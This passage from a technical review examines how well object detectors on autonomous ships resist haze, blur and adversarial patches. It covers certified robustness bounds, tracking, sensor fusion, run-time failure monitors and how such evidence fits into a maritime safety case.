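On 5,000 COCO photographs, smoothing lowered the average precision of the detector YOLOv3 from 48.7% to about 32% at an IoU of 0.5, even without an attack. The average precision guaranteed under attack was about 4.2% for YOLOv3 and below 2% for Mask R-CNN and Faster R-CNN. An actual attack on the smoothed YOLOv3 lowered recall by only 1.1%, which Chiang and colleagues take as a sign that the bound is loose. The bound may well be loose, although a stronger attack could have lowered recall further.

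The smoothed detector also takes 2,000 times as much computation as the original. At the 153 frames per second that Wang and colleagues measured for YOLOv8n, 2,000 runs would take 13 seconds. Two vessels closing at 20 knots would get about 134 metres nearer while the software processed one frame.

### Interval bounds on a box

Another method follows a range of inputs through the network. Suppose one unit computes 2*a* − 3*b* + 1, where *a* lies between 0.4 and 0.5 and *b* between 0.1 and 0.2. Its output must lie between 1.2 and 1.7. The software passes this range to the next layer and continues until it has a range for each of the network's outputs.

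The ranges are often too wide because the calculation does not account for how values depend on each other. If *a* lies between 0.4 and 0.5, simple interval arithmetic puts *a* − *a* between −0.1 and 0.1, although the answer is always 0. Such errors grow from layer to layer. More precise methods, such as CROWN, carry linear formulas through the network, which preserves some of the dependence between values.

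*Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) extended this approach to IoU for a system that finds runways during an aircraft's landing approach. Plain interval arithmetic treats the overlap and the union of two boxes as if they varied separately. For the 10 by 10 boat with edges that can move by one pixel, it divides the smallest overlap, 64, by the largest conceivable union, 180, and gets an IoU of 0.36, although no single box has both values. The paper's method instead uses the fact that IoU falls as any edge moves away from its true position. The worst case is therefore always one of the 16 extreme boxes, which gives the correct value of 0.64.

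The test used 40 simulated pictures of one airport in clear weather, each reduced to 256 by 256 pixels. The table shows the share of runway boxes certified to keep an IoU of at least 0.5, assuming brightness runs from 0 to 1.

| Change | Certified shares at three strengths |
|---|---|
| Noise, each value separately | 97.2% at 0.10 grey levels, 75.0% at 0.15, 27.8% at 0.20 |
| Brightness, all values together | 94.4% at 1.0 grey level, 86.1% at 1.5, 66.7% at 2.0 |

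The certificates cover brightness changes about ten times as large as changes to independent pixels, because a brightness change shifts all pixels together. Even so, they cover only two grey levels, a change nobody would notice. Certification also failed more often when the runway was far away and its bounding box was small, which would be a problem for distant boats too.

The network in this experiment always returns exactly one box, with no confidence score. It can misplace the box but cannot omit it, so the certificates do not rule out a missed detection. The YOLO benchmark, by contrast, checks the confidence score but sets no minimum IoU.

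Certifying the first stage also does not certify the whole system, because the combined system gets the smaller of the two stages' noise limits. *LARD 2.0* (2026) describes separate work that verified the stage after detection, a network that finds key points on the runway. When Cohen and colleagues compared the two sets of results, every runway box in the first stage withstood noise of 0.0002, but the second stage was fully certified only at 0.00000001.

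### Masking out a patch

A certificate against an adversarial patch has to hold for any change within one region of the image. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) does this by covering the patch without knowing where it is. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image and runs the detector twice for each line, blacking out a different side each time, which makes 120 runs. Some of these partial images exclude the patch completely, so the attacker cannot influence the boxes found there.

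The software runs the detector on both the full image and partial images, then removes duplicates. It drops a box from a partial image if more than 60% of its area lies inside a box of the same class from the full image. An attacker could try to create a false box that makes the software drop the good one. But the false box must overlap most of the good box, so if the good box fits the boat well, the false box still covers part of the boat.

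To certify an object, the software checks whether, for every permitted patch position, some partial image excludes the patch but still gives a suitable box. The table shows certified recall, the share of all objects that pass this check, for a square patch covering 1% of the image. The detectors' ordinary recall was 80% on VOC, another public collection of everyday photographs, and 60% on COCO.

| Patch position | VOC, YOLOR | VOC, Swin | COCO, YOLOR | COCO, Swin |
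|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 58.9% | 68.0% | 41.5% | 34.9% |
| Close to it | 46.7% | 55.2% | 28.8% | 24.8% |
| On it | 18.0% | 22.5% | 15.5% | 11.7% |

Average precision on clean images fell by only about one point. These results are much stronger than those for median smoothing, but the standard for success is lower. A box counts if it covers any part of the object, even if the box is far too large. That might be enough to warn a ship's crew, but a planner could not work out a reliable bearing from a box that covers half the horizon.

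The method also gives little protection to a small boat with a patch on its own hull. In a frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, the vertical lines are about 62 pixels apart and the horizontal ones about 35. If a boat fits between neighbouring lines in both directions, any mask that covers a patch on the boat covers the whole boat. A patch on a nearby quay is less of a problem, because a line can separate it from the boat.

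With the 120 extra runs, YOLOv8n would process about 1.3 frames a second on the hardware Wang and colleagues used. Xiang and colleagues reached 25 frames a second on VOC, but they used eight graphics cards and further optimisation. Their standard guarantee covers one patch. When they adapted the method to two smaller patches and tested it on 200 VOC images, certified recall for patches on the object was 5.1%.

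*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports that the computation needed for certified defences grows exponentially with the number of patches. In its tests, some defences without guarantees also had higher average precision than the certified ones, but those results apply only to the attack it used.

### Fog as a single number

The certificates above cover small changes or small regions, but fog greatly changes the whole image. In the earlier example, haze reduced a hull's contrast by 23 grey levels at a quarter of a mile. A change of 23 levels in every pixel value has a Euclidean length of 100, almost 280 times the limit that Chiang and colleagues certified.

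Fog cannot change each pixel independently. In the uniform version of the haze formula, one number, *t*, determines the whole image once the clear picture and the haze brightness are fixed. Verification software can divide the range of *t* into 16 short pieces, calculate a bound for each and keep the worst bound. By comparison, dividing the range of every pixel value in two would produce 2 to the power of 1,228,800 cases.

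*DeepCert* (2021) applied this idea to image classifiers under haze. It points out that passing a test at one strength does not guarantee robustness at lower strengths. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) tried to certify car-steering networks under rain and fog filters, and many certifications failed in heavy simulated weather.

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, also studied steering networks, using a driving simulator. They rendered a clear and a foggy picture from the same camera position and blended them:

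*x(s) = x_clear + s · (x_fog − x_clear), with s from 0 to 1*

They did the same for night and low sun. For one network trained only in clear conditions, the average steering error was 69% of the allowed limit in full fog but 101% at *s* = 0.41. In low sun, it was 37% at full strength and 187% at *s* = 0.60. A check at full strength alone would have passed both cases. In driving simulations at full strength, the car left its lane in both conditions even though the calculated error was within the limit. The limit is therefore only a rough guide to what the car does, and Ghalan and colleagues say that the intermediate strengths need their own driving tests.

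They first tried the haze formula instead of rendered fog. The formula reproduced the simulator's pictures fairly well, but the network reacted far more strongly to it than to rendered fog, so they dropped it. A certificate based on formula fog may not hold in the fog a ship meets, even if the two look similar.

Blending a hazy picture with the clear one makes distant ships easier to see than they would be in real, thinner haze. With visibility of 2 nautical miles, a hull keeps 61% of its contrast at a quarter of a mile and 14% at one mile. A half-and-half blend raises these figures to 81% and 57%. Real haze that left 81% at a quarter of a mile would leave only 42% at one mile. A certificate over such blends would therefore not cover all thinner haze.

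### Blur, glare and camera movement

*veriFIRE* (2026) describes an industrial project that verifies a wildfire-detection network under blur. Two numbers define the blur's position, one its spread and one its intensity. The manufacturer's blur formula was too complex for the verification software, so the team trained a small network to approximate it and placed that network in front of the detector. The proof covers the approximation rather than the formula itself, but *veriFIRE* describes the difference as negligible compared with sensor noise.

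Glare at a fixed position could be fairly simple to verify in the same way. Its strength is one number, and capping brightness at full white is a simple function that verification software can handle. If the sun's position in the image can also vary, the problem is harder because each pixel's brightness follows a complicated curve.

Camera movement causes the same difficulty. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) tested a classifier that decides whether a runway is visible. Only 16% of the test images could be certified for camera shifts of 10 centimetres, and only 1% for rotations of one degree. A pitching vessel easily rotates its camera more than that. The network had no special training for robustness, which may have lowered the certification rates.

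### No certified marine detector

There appears to be no published certificate against missed detections for a marine vessel detector, nor one that covers haze for any ordinary camera detector. The closest marine work that *LipSSD* identifies is a study by Becktor and colleagues. They limited how strongly each layer of their network could react to a change in its input, then measured the detector's robustness to noise and blur on a two-class maritime dataset, but they provided no certificates. *LipSSD* places similar limits on a larger detector but leaves the part that predicts box coordinates unrestricted, so it offers no guarantee for the boxes.

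A first marine certificate could use the ship images that Feng and colleagues rendered at 11 levels of visibility. Blending only between neighbouring levels would keep the error at long distances small. For each ship, the software would then try to prove that at least one well-placed box stays above the detection threshold throughout each interval between neighbouring levels. With current methods, this would probably require a much smaller detector than those in the marine benchmarks, and the proof would cover only rendered haze.

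## Tracking, other sensors and run-time monitors

No remedy yet prevents every missed detection, so a ship needs ways to cope with the rest. Short gaps in detection are the easiest to handle because the ship's system detected the vessel before the gap.

### Carrying a vessel through a gap

For every frame, a typical tracker predicts where each known vessel should appear, matches the detector's new boxes to these predictions, and corrects its estimates of position and speed. If no box matches a vessel, the tracker keeps the prediction and tries again in the next frame.

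The prediction gets worse as the gap gets longer. Suppose the tracker knows a boat's position in the image to within 1 pixel and its speed to within 2 pixels per second. After *T* seconds without a detection, the uncertainty in pixels is

*σ = √(1² + (2T)²)*

After three missed frames at ten frames a second, the predicted position is off by 1.2 pixels, which hardly matters for a boat nine pixels tall. The error grows to 10 pixels after five seconds and 60 after half a minute. By then the prediction may be closer to a wave crest or another boat than to the boat itself. A change of course during the gap makes the error larger.

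When a box finally matches, a Kalman filter, the usual method for this step, moves the estimate part of the way from the prediction to the box. If the box's own error is *r*, that part is

*K = σ²/(σ² + r²)*

With *r* = 1 pixel, *K* is 58% after three missed frames and 99% after five seconds. After the longer gap, the tracker practically restarts from the new box, so a false alarm in the wrong place would move the track almost entirely to that place.

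Small boats are also harder to match. If a 10 by 10 pixel box reappears 12 pixels to one side of its predicted position, it does not overlap the predicted box, and the IoU is 0. Liu and colleagues describe a marine tracker, Sea-IoUTracker, that enlarges the boxes when ordinary matching fails. Adding five pixels on every side raises the IoU in this example to 0.25, but it also makes boats that are close together easier to confuse.

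A tracker can also accept boxes with lower confidence where it predicts a vessel. In the invented threshold example in the section on training, a threshold of 0.10 produced 868 false alarms in 1,000 frames. If they were spread evenly over a frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, a search area of 40 by 40 pixels would contain one about every two and a half minutes. The true rate would be higher, because false alarms cluster among the waves near the horizon, where distant boats also appear. Still, lowering the threshold only in the search area adds far fewer false alarms than lowering it across the whole image.

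None of this helps with a vessel that the detector has never found, because the tracker has no position to predict from. Suppose a tracker starts a track once it gets boxes in three of five frames. If the detector finds a boat in 30% of frames, independently, any five frames have a 16% chance of starting a track, so the tracker will probably start one within five seconds. It can then bridge many of the remaining gaps. But if a smear of salt hides the boat in every frame, the tracker never starts a track. Real misses tend to persist like this, as the calculation with correlated frames showed.

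Some trackers need a detector or a person to point out the vessel in the first frame, but not after that. They store a small picture of the vessel and search each new frame for the best match, so they can follow a vessel that the detector has stopped finding. Liu and colleagues describe one that stops updating its stored picture when something blocks the view, so that it does not learn the obstruction instead. They also cite a test of 14 trackers on 182 maritime videos, in which general-purpose trackers did worse than on their usual material and retraining on marine scenes helped.

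### Detectors that use several frames

A detector can also use motion before it outputs any boxes. This might help it find a boat too small to recognise in a single image, but rain, waves and swaying trees also move, so bad weather could cancel the benefit.

Van Lier, van Leeuwen and colleagues tested this at the Dutch research organisation TNO in *Evaluation of Spatio-Temporal Small Object Detection in Real-World Adverse Weather Conditions* (2025). They compared an ordinary YOLOv8 with a version that takes three grey images, taken one second apart, in place of the three colour channels. Both models were trained mainly on fair-weather video. The test videos showed people, vehicles and animals in real wind, rain and haze, filmed by fixed cameras on land, most of them 30 metres above grassy dunes. The table gives average precision on a scale from 0 to 1.

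| Conditions | Labelled objects | One frame, all sizes | Three frames, all sizes | One frame, under 10 pixels | Three frames, under 10 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 2,506 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Wind | 366 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.79 |
| Rain | 235 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Haze | 867 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.66 |

The three-frame detector did better in every condition, and wind and rain hardly affected it. The conditions are harder to compare than the detectors, because the clear videos include other scenes and smaller objects. The one-frame detector's score of 0.67 in rain also looks doubtful. It is higher than the score in any of the five size groups, and the paper's text gives 0.61 as the detector's best result.

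Haze reduced both detectors' scores on the smallest objects, by 35% for the single-frame version and 19% for the three-frame version. Extra training with simulated haze raised the three-frame score for these objects from 0.66 to 0.77, but did not help the single-frame detector, which scored 0.39. A faint object a few pixels across may have no recognisable shape left but still be detectable by its movement.

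Van Lier and colleagues used lenient criteria for these scores. They enlarged small boxes to at least 15 pixels a side and accepted an IoU of 0.25, which makes sense when the aim is to notice an object rather than outline it. The rain result comes from only 79 frames.

At sea, the camera pitches and rolls, so the ship would have to steady the images first, for example by aligning them on the horizon.

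A vessel on a collision course poses a harder problem because it hardly moves across the image. At 500 metres and a closing speed of 20 knots, the nine-pixel-tall boat grows by only a fifth of a pixel per second. A motion-based detector may therefore have the least motion to use when the vessel is most dangerous, although a still patch among moving waves could also be a clue. The TNO videos are not enough to determine whether such vessels are harder to detect.

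### What each sensor misses

Other sensors can find vessels that leave no usable trace in the camera image. The next table draws on a comparison by Liu and colleagues. S-band and X-band are the two common kinds of ship radar, and X-band has the shorter wavelength. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses.

| Sensor | Main strength | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal camera | Works in darkness | Objects against a warm background, or in heavy rain |
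| AIS | Identity, course and speed at long range | Boats with no transmitter, or with it switched off |
| S-band radar | Long range in bad weather | Small boats, and boats among strong wave echoes |
| X-band radar | Finer detail, with range resolved to 1–15 metres | Weak reflectors among waves, rain or snow |
| Lidar | Shape and distance to within centimetres | Distant objects, and objects in rain, snow or haze |
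| Millimetre-wave radar | Position and speed in three dimensions in most weather | Distant objects, or objects in heavy rain |

Unlike the other sensors, AIS relies entirely on what other vessels report. A kayak or a drifting container therefore does not appear, and a false message can show a ship where there is none.

Radar detects metal ships well in fog, but a low wooden or plastic boat returns a weak echo. Waves also return echoes, and a setting that removes them can remove the boat's echo too. Radar also separates objects poorly from side to side, because a beam one degree wide covers 35 metres at two kilometres. The camera has about 26 pixels across the same angle, so two boats side by side may appear as one radar contact but two camera boxes.

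AIS positions are accurate to about ten metres. At 500 metres, an error of ten metres across the line of sight moves a boat's expected position in the image by 30 pixels, more than three times the height of the boat in the example. The software that matches contacts from different sensors has to allow for such errors, so in crowded water it may pair a radar echo with the wrong boat.

A thermal camera avoids much of this difficulty because it can share the visible camera's viewpoint. In *Visible and Infrared Image Fusion Framework based on RetinaNet for Marine Environment* (2019), Farahnakian, Poikonen and colleagues merged visible and thermal images from a vessel in the Finnish archipelago before running a detector on them. The table shows average precision in per cent for the best version of their network.

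| Object | Visible | Thermal | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger vessel | 65.2 | 63.7 | 68.4 |
| Motorboat | 56.1 | 59.2 | 58.7 |
| Sailing boat | 45.8 | 43.9 | 52.2 |
| Docked vessel | 67.3 | 64.8 | 67.8 |
| Vessel too distant to classify | 27.9 | 24.6 | 27.3 |
| Buoy | 17.9 | 14.6 | 16.6 |

Farahnakian and colleagues describe the merged images as better for all objects, but their figures show small losses for buoys and distant vessels. They also found that the detector did not reliably detect objects smaller than 16 by 16 pixels. With the camera used in the earlier examples, a boat three metres high reaches that size at about 280 metres, or 27 seconds away at a closing speed of 20 knots. The detector is now old, and the study does not separate day from night results, although a thermal camera should help most at night. Still, a second camera is unlikely to solve the problem of detecting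 small boats if they cover only a few pixels in its image.

### Finding the water instead of the boat

A vessel detector finds only the kinds of object it has learned. Žust and Kristan (2022), in *Learning with Weak Annotations for Robust Maritime Obstacle Detection*, point out that such detection works for compact, well-defined objects but leaves out piers, shorelines and floating fences. Floating obstacles also vary too much for a training set to cover them all.

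In water segmentation, a network labels every pixel as water, sky or obstacle, and anything that interrupts the water counts as an obstacle. The network does not need a class for upturned dinghies or floating logs if it can distinguish them from water. Unlike a list of bounding boxes, the labelled image also shows the planner where the ship can go.

The method depends on recognising water, whose appearance changes with the light and the wind. Žust and Kristan report that the networks of the time still struggled with waves, reflections and sun glitter, especially within 15 metres of the boat. A network can mistake a few pixels of a floating obstacle for water without causing a collision, but if it mistakes a patch of open water for an obstacle, the boat stops for no reason. WaSR, a design that uses motion sensors to estimate where the horizon lies, halved the number of false detections.

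Labelling every pixel of one marine picture for training takes about 20 minutes. Žust and Kristan cut this work by a factor of twenty by having people draw only the water's edge and boxes around floating objects. Software then fills in the remaining labels step by step. Networks trained this way did better than the same networks trained on full labels.

A ship could run a segmentation network alongside its detector and investigate any obstacle region where the detector drew no box. This would catch objects outside the detector's classes, and perhaps some boats that score just under its threshold. But both networks use the same image, so neither can find a boat that haze has completely hidden, and tiny boats are hard for segmentation too.

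### Accepting a contact or demanding confirmation

The designers of a ship with several sensors have to decide what happens when only one of them reports a vessel. Suppose the camera misses 10% of encounters and the radar misses 5%, independently of each other. The camera produces four false contacts an hour, as in the earlier threshold example, and the radar produces two.

If the ship accepts a contact from either sensor, it misses only the encounters that both miss:

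*0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5%*

It also gets all six false contacts an hour. If the ship demands agreement, it misses every encounter that either sensor misses:

*1 − 0.90 × 0.95 = 14.5%*

If a system reports a vessel only when both the camera and a second sensor detect it, hardly any false contacts remain, because two false alarms rarely occur in the same place at the same time. But the ship misses more vessels than it would with the camera alone. "Sensor fusion" can mean this arrangement or one that accepts a detection from either sensor, so readers can't tell much about a system's safety from the term alone.

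A compromise is to require detection by any two of three sensors. If the third is AIS and 30% of vessels do not transmit, the overall miss rate is 4.7%. For those 30%, the camera and radar must both detect the vessel, so the miss rate is again 14.5%. Many of them would be small boats, which are harder than the average vessel for both sensors to detect, so their true miss rate would be higher.

### The Plymouth fusion study

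Walter and colleagues built a system of the confirming kind in their 2025 study at Plymouth, using data from the uncrewed craft Bauza. Three small YOLOv8 networks find contacts in the camera picture, on the radar screen and on the AIS display. The software then checks whether other sensors confirm each contact, whether the positions agree, and whether details such as the vessel's size match. Each check raises or lowers the contact's confidence by a fixed amount:

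*C = C₀ ± δ₁ ± δ₂ ± δ₃, limited to the range from 0 to 1*

The study measures the mean squared error of this confidence, where lower is better. Every contact tested in the attacks was false, so the correct confidence was 0.

| Attack | No defence | With fusion | Other defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation of the radar and AIS displays | 0.499 | 0.323 | 0.195 (JPEG compression) |
| Patch in the camera picture | 0.254 | 0.000 | 0.199 (adversarial training) |
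| One false AIS or radar contact | 0.513 | 0.000 | |
| Three false contacts | 0.645 | 0.514 | |
| Five false contacts | 0.622 | 0.444 | |

The square root of each figure is a rough estimate of the confidence behind it. Under perturbation, false contacts had a typical confidence of 0.71 without a defence, 0.57 with fusion and 0.44 with compression. Fusion helped less than compression, and because all three values are above the detection threshold of 0.3, it would not have removed most of the false contacts. Fusion removed all the false contacts caused by patches, because nothing on radar or AIS confirmed them. It was much less effective against three or five false signals than against one, perhaps because some of them confirmed each other.

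The extra checks also raised average processing time from 0.10 to 0.28 seconds, which allows fewer than four updates a second. The team had not yet optimised the software.

All these attacks created false contacts rather than hiding vessels, so the results do not show how fusion affects missed detections. Walter and colleagues suggest that the same checks might expose an attempt to hide an object, but they did not test this.

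The rule that removes false contacts could even hide a real boat, though this is an inference from the design and the study did not measure it. Suppose the camera gives a confidence of 0.57 to a small wooden boat that has no AIS transmitter and whose radar echo is lost among the waves. If each failed check subtracts 0.3, the paper's example value, the first lowers the confidence to 0.27 and the second to 0.

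The test without attacks gives some support for this concern. Over 300 scenes in which all contacts were real, fusion reduced the average error from 0.171 to 0.121. But the individual errors, each equal to one minus the confidence, had a range of 0.775, so at least one error was that large or larger. That real contact therefore had a confidence of 0.225 or less, and a threshold of 0.3 applied after fusion would have dropped it.

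The system reduces the danger by showing the adjusted confidence to an operator instead of deleting contacts, and by counting a missing radar echo against a contact only if the object is large enough and within range. But size is hard to judge from a camera alone because it requires knowing the distance. For avoiding collisions, it would be safer if agreement between the sensors raised a contact's confidence and disagreement triggered a closer look without lowering the confidence.

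### When two sensors fail together

The benefit of a second sensor depends on how often both fail at once. If two sensors each miss 1% of encounters and their misses are independent, both miss

*0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01%*

Now suppose that 5% of each sensor's misses have a cause that affects both, such as a power failure or very heavy rain. The joint rate is then

*0.05 × 0.01 + (0.95 × 0.01)² = 0.059%*

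or about 0.06%, almost six times as high. The common cause accounts for 85% of it. A third sensor with the same weakness would lower the rate only to 0.05%, where three fully independent sensors would have reached 0.0001%. After the second sensor, it is therefore more useful to remove common causes than to add equipment.

Some of these causes are easy to overlook. Salt and spray on a window affect every camera behind it. An error in the ship's heading shifts both radar and AIS contacts against the camera picture. Several sensors may also send their data through one computer.

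The other vessel can be a common cause as well, even if the sensors have nothing in common. Suppose 5% of encounters are with small, low boats, and the camera and the radar each miss 15% of these. To miss 1% overall, each sensor must then miss about 0.26% of the other vessels. Even if the misses are independent for every type of boat, the joint rate is

*0.05 × 0.15² + 0.95 × 0.0026² = 0.11%*

This is 11 times what it would be if the camera and radar missed vessels independently, and nearly all of it comes from the small boats. The tester can't learn this from separate miss rates for each sensor, and has to record both in the same encounters and count how often both miss.

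### Predicting a miss

A run-time monitor checks a detector while it is running and warns when its output may be wrong. Many monitors flag unfamiliar images, but a detector can fail on a familiar scene and work well on an unfamiliar one. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes a monitor trained to predict misses directly, though for people in everyday photographs rather than vessels.

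They first ran YOLOv8 on labelled photographs and marked each one as unsafe if the detector had missed at least one person. The monitor learns from these marks. It takes the detector's internal features and a description of the same image from DINO, a general-purpose vision network, and condenses each into a list of 64 numbers. It then computes the cosine of the angle between the two lists, *a* and *b*:

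*cos α = (a · b)/(|a| |b|)*

The networks are trained to make the angle small for safe images and large for unsafe ones. The monitor accepts an image if the cosine is above 0.843, which means an angle of less than about 33 degrees. Two random lists of this length typically have a cosine within about 0.125 of zero, so an image for which both networks produce essentially random lists should trigger a warning by default.

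Zimmermann and colleagues set the limit so that 5% of safe images would cause a false alarm. Among the accepted images, the detector found 84.5% of people, compared with 64.3% over all images. Three methods that look for unfamiliar images reached 65.1% to 65.5%. The comparison is uneven because these methods had no examples of failures to learn from, but a simpler monitor trained on the same marks with DINO alone still reached only 69.1%.

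The monitor raises recall by rejecting difficult images, not by finding people the detector missed. The paper does not report how many images it rejected, but the two recall figures give a minimum for the share of people in them. The people found in accepted images cannot outnumber those found in all images, so accepted images contain at most 64.3/84.5, or 76%, of all the people. Rejected images therefore contain at least 24%, and probably more, since the detector must have found some people in those too.

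The gain was smaller in photographs of rain, snow and fog, where recall rose from 66.1% to 71.4% with the same limit. That figure is more relevant to ships. The test photographs also all contain people, whereas most frames at sea may contain no vessel, so a marine monitor would have to avoid false alarms on empty water.

At ten frames a second, a false-alarm rate of 5% would mean a false warning every two seconds on average. A ship could wait for several warnings in a row before acting, but neighbouring frames are so similar that false warnings would cluster too. The monitor also has to run the second network alongside the detector. Zimmermann and colleagues did not measure the delay this adds, and they suggest checking only every few frames.

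A ship with AIS or radar can use a simpler check that needs no training. Whenever another sensor reports a vessel that should be in the camera's view, the software can record whether the detector has found it. If the detector misses six of ten such vessels, there is a problem with the camera, the weather or the detector. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because vessels that transmit AIS or return a strong radar echo are mostly larger than the boats the detector is likely to miss.

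### Acting on a warning

Zimmermann and colleagues mention two possible responses to a warning: a manoeuvre that minimises risk and a call to a human operator. For a ship, the manoeuvre would often mean slowing down. Suppose the detector normally finds a drifting boat at 280 metres, but only at 140 metres in haze. The ship covers those 140 metres in 14 seconds at 20 knots, but takes 54 seconds at 5 knots and also needs much less distance to stop.

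Calling an operator also takes time. A ship at 20 knots travels about 200 metres in the 20 seconds an operator might need to understand the scene, so it should slow down before calling. The operator also needs radar or a thermal image, because thick haze can hide a boat from people too.

Stopping is not always the safest choice. In a narrow channel, a stopped ship can drift aground or block the vessels behind it, and in a crossing situation COLREG may require a ship to keep its course and speed. Designers therefore have to work out before the voyage how the ship should respond depending on where it is, along with the rules that a safety case must satisfy. They also have to keep false warnings rare, or crews and remote operators will start to ignore the monitor.

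## Robustness evidence in a ship's safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a ship is acceptably safe in stated operating conditions. It starts from a possible accident and works down to what each component, including the detector, has to achieve. The example below does this for one kind of collision. The ship, the traffic figures and the limits are invented, and a real safety case would need evidence for each.

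### From a collision to a permitted miss rate

A coastal cargo ship sails at 12 knots with nobody on watch aboard and a remote operator ashore. The hazard is a collision with a small craft that none of the ship's sensors has detected, such as an open plastic boat with a weak radar echo and no AIS transmitter.

Suppose the ship meets 2,000 small craft a year, and one in 100 is on a collision course. In nine out of ten of those cases, the other boat moves out of the way. That leaves two encounters a year in which only the ship can prevent a collision. If the owner and the flag state (the country where the ship is registered) accept at most one such collision in 500 years of service, or 0.002 a year, the ship may miss

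*0.002 / 2 = 0.1%*

of small craft, provided it avoids every boat it detects in time. If the radar misses 20% of small craft, the camera may miss at most

*0.1% / 20% = 0.5%*

of the boats that the radar has missed. This step does not assume that the two sensors fail independently, because the limit applies only to boats the radar missed. But the tester then has to measure the camera on those boats, which are probably smaller and lower than average.

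Supporting the 0.5% limit takes about 600 of these encounters without a miss, by the rule given earlier. The ship has 400 a year, so the trial would last 18 months, or six months with three identical ships.

The camera's allowed miss rate depends heavily on how other boats behave, which no image test can measure. If they move away in only half of the cases, perhaps because many are anglers at anchor, avoiding a collision depends on the ship alone in ten encounters a year. The camera can then miss at most 0.1% of the boats the radar misses, and the trial needs 3,000 encounters.

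### Detection range and visibility

The ship also has to detect the boat early enough. Suppose it needs one minute to confirm the track, one to choose a manoeuvre and four to turn clear. If small craft travel at up to 8 knots, the two vessels close at up to 20 knots, and the camera must find the boat at

*20 knots × 6/60 hours = 2 nautical miles*

or 3.7 kilometres. With the camera used in the earlier examples, a boat three metres high is 1.2 pixels tall at that distance. No training or image processing will make that a reliable detection, so the argument fails before anyone adds fog.

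A lens with a vertical field of view of about three degrees would make the boat about 16 pixels tall, the size below which Farahnakian and colleagues found detection unreliable. Such a camera covers less than six degrees of the horizon, so watching the half circle ahead would take more than 30 cameras. One degree of pitch would shift the picture by a third of its height. A single stabilised camera could sweep the horizon instead, but each boat would appear in far fewer frames. The designer could also slow the ship down, or show that a newer detector can find smaller boats.

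Suppose the designer solves this problem, and tests show that the detector needs 21% of a boat's clear-air contrast. Under the haze law, a boat 2 nautical miles away keeps that much contrast when visibility is 5 nautical miles. The remaining contrast depends only on the ratio of distance to visibility, so the detection range shrinks in proportion to visibility, and the ship has to slow down in thicker haze to keep its six minutes.

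| Visibility (nautical miles) | Detection range (nautical miles) | Highest closing speed (knots) | Ship's highest speed (knots) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 | 20 | 12 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 16 | 8 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 12 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 8 | 0 |

At a visibility of 2 nautical miles, a crewed ship would normally keep moving, but this one has to stop because the other boat's speed uses up the whole allowance. The proportional rule is probably stricter than it needs to be, because a nearer boat covers more pixels and the detector may find it at lower contrast. Tests on haze with a known visibility in metres, like the images Feng and colleagues rendered, could replace the rule with measured ranges and might let the ship keep moving.

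### Matching the evidence to the claims

The example now contains several separate claims, and they need different kinds of evidence.

| Claim | Main evidence | A common weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The camera finds small craft at 2 nautical miles in clear daylight | Sea trials with boats at known distances | The trial boats are larger than the ones the ship will meet |
| The range shrinks with visibility as the table predicts | Haze tests with visibility in metres, then trials in real haze | Uniform fog that ignores distance |
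| The camera misses at most 0.5% of the boats the radar misses | About 600 independent encounters | Many approaches by one boat in one week's weather |
| The ship notices when it leaves its operating conditions | Trials that run into fog, dusk and spray | A visibility meter that measures only the air around the ship |
| The ship slows down or stops safely | Full-scale trials of each manoeuvre | Trials in open water only |
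| An outsider cannot easily hide a boat | Attack tests on the complete system | One attack method, one detector |

Corruption tests bear mostly on the second claim. Developers can run them on every version of a detector and use the results to choose which conditions to test in expensive sea trials. A failure is more informative than a pass. A detector that loses most small craft under a slight blur has a weakness worth fixing, even if real blur looks a little different, but the developer can't infer the miss rate in real weather from a pass.

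Attack tests support the claim about outsiders and can also show how narrow the detector's margins are. In their red-teaming framework, Walter and colleagues advise testers to report which areas they could not examine thoroughly and which assumptions they made. A safety case needs this information as much as the test results, because untested attacks leave gaps in the argument.

Certified bounds could support a narrow claim, for example that no brightness change of one grey level makes the detector miss the boat in a set of recorded frames. This would rule out some causes of flicker in those frames. The bounds provide little evidence that the system meets the 0.5% limit, because they cover individual images and changes far smaller than the haze in the table.

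### What the standards ask for

AMLAS, which Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021, is a method for building the part of a safety case that deals with a machine-learning component. Its six stages are defining the component's role in the system, setting its safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. The developers have to justify their work at each stage. The safety requirements cover performance, such as the 0.5% limit, and robustness, such as meeting that limit whenever visibility is at least 5 nautical miles. The developers verify the model on data they did not use to build it.

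Corruption tests belong mainly in the verification stage, after someone has turned the operating conditions into requirements. Running a benchmark first and then declaring the score acceptable reverses this order.

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety functions, such as an automatic shutdown in a chemical plant. It sorts these functions into four safety integrity levels. For functions in frequent use, the second level allows between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. If the ship in the example spends 6,000 hours a year at sea, 0.002 collisions a year is about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is in that range.

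A target failure rate is hard to apply to a detector. It works best for random hardware failures, such as a broken circuit, whose frequency engineers can estimate from experience with similar parts. A detector that misses a boat in haze will miss it again if it gets the same frame. The miss is therefore a systematic failure, which has a definite cause that only a change to the design or its use can remove. IEC 61508 deals with such failures through disciplined development against a written specification, but nobody can completely specify what a boat looks like.

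ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually called TR 5469, addresses this gap. It classifies a component by how the system uses it and by how well developers can show that it is safe. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces the TR 5469 text unchanged.

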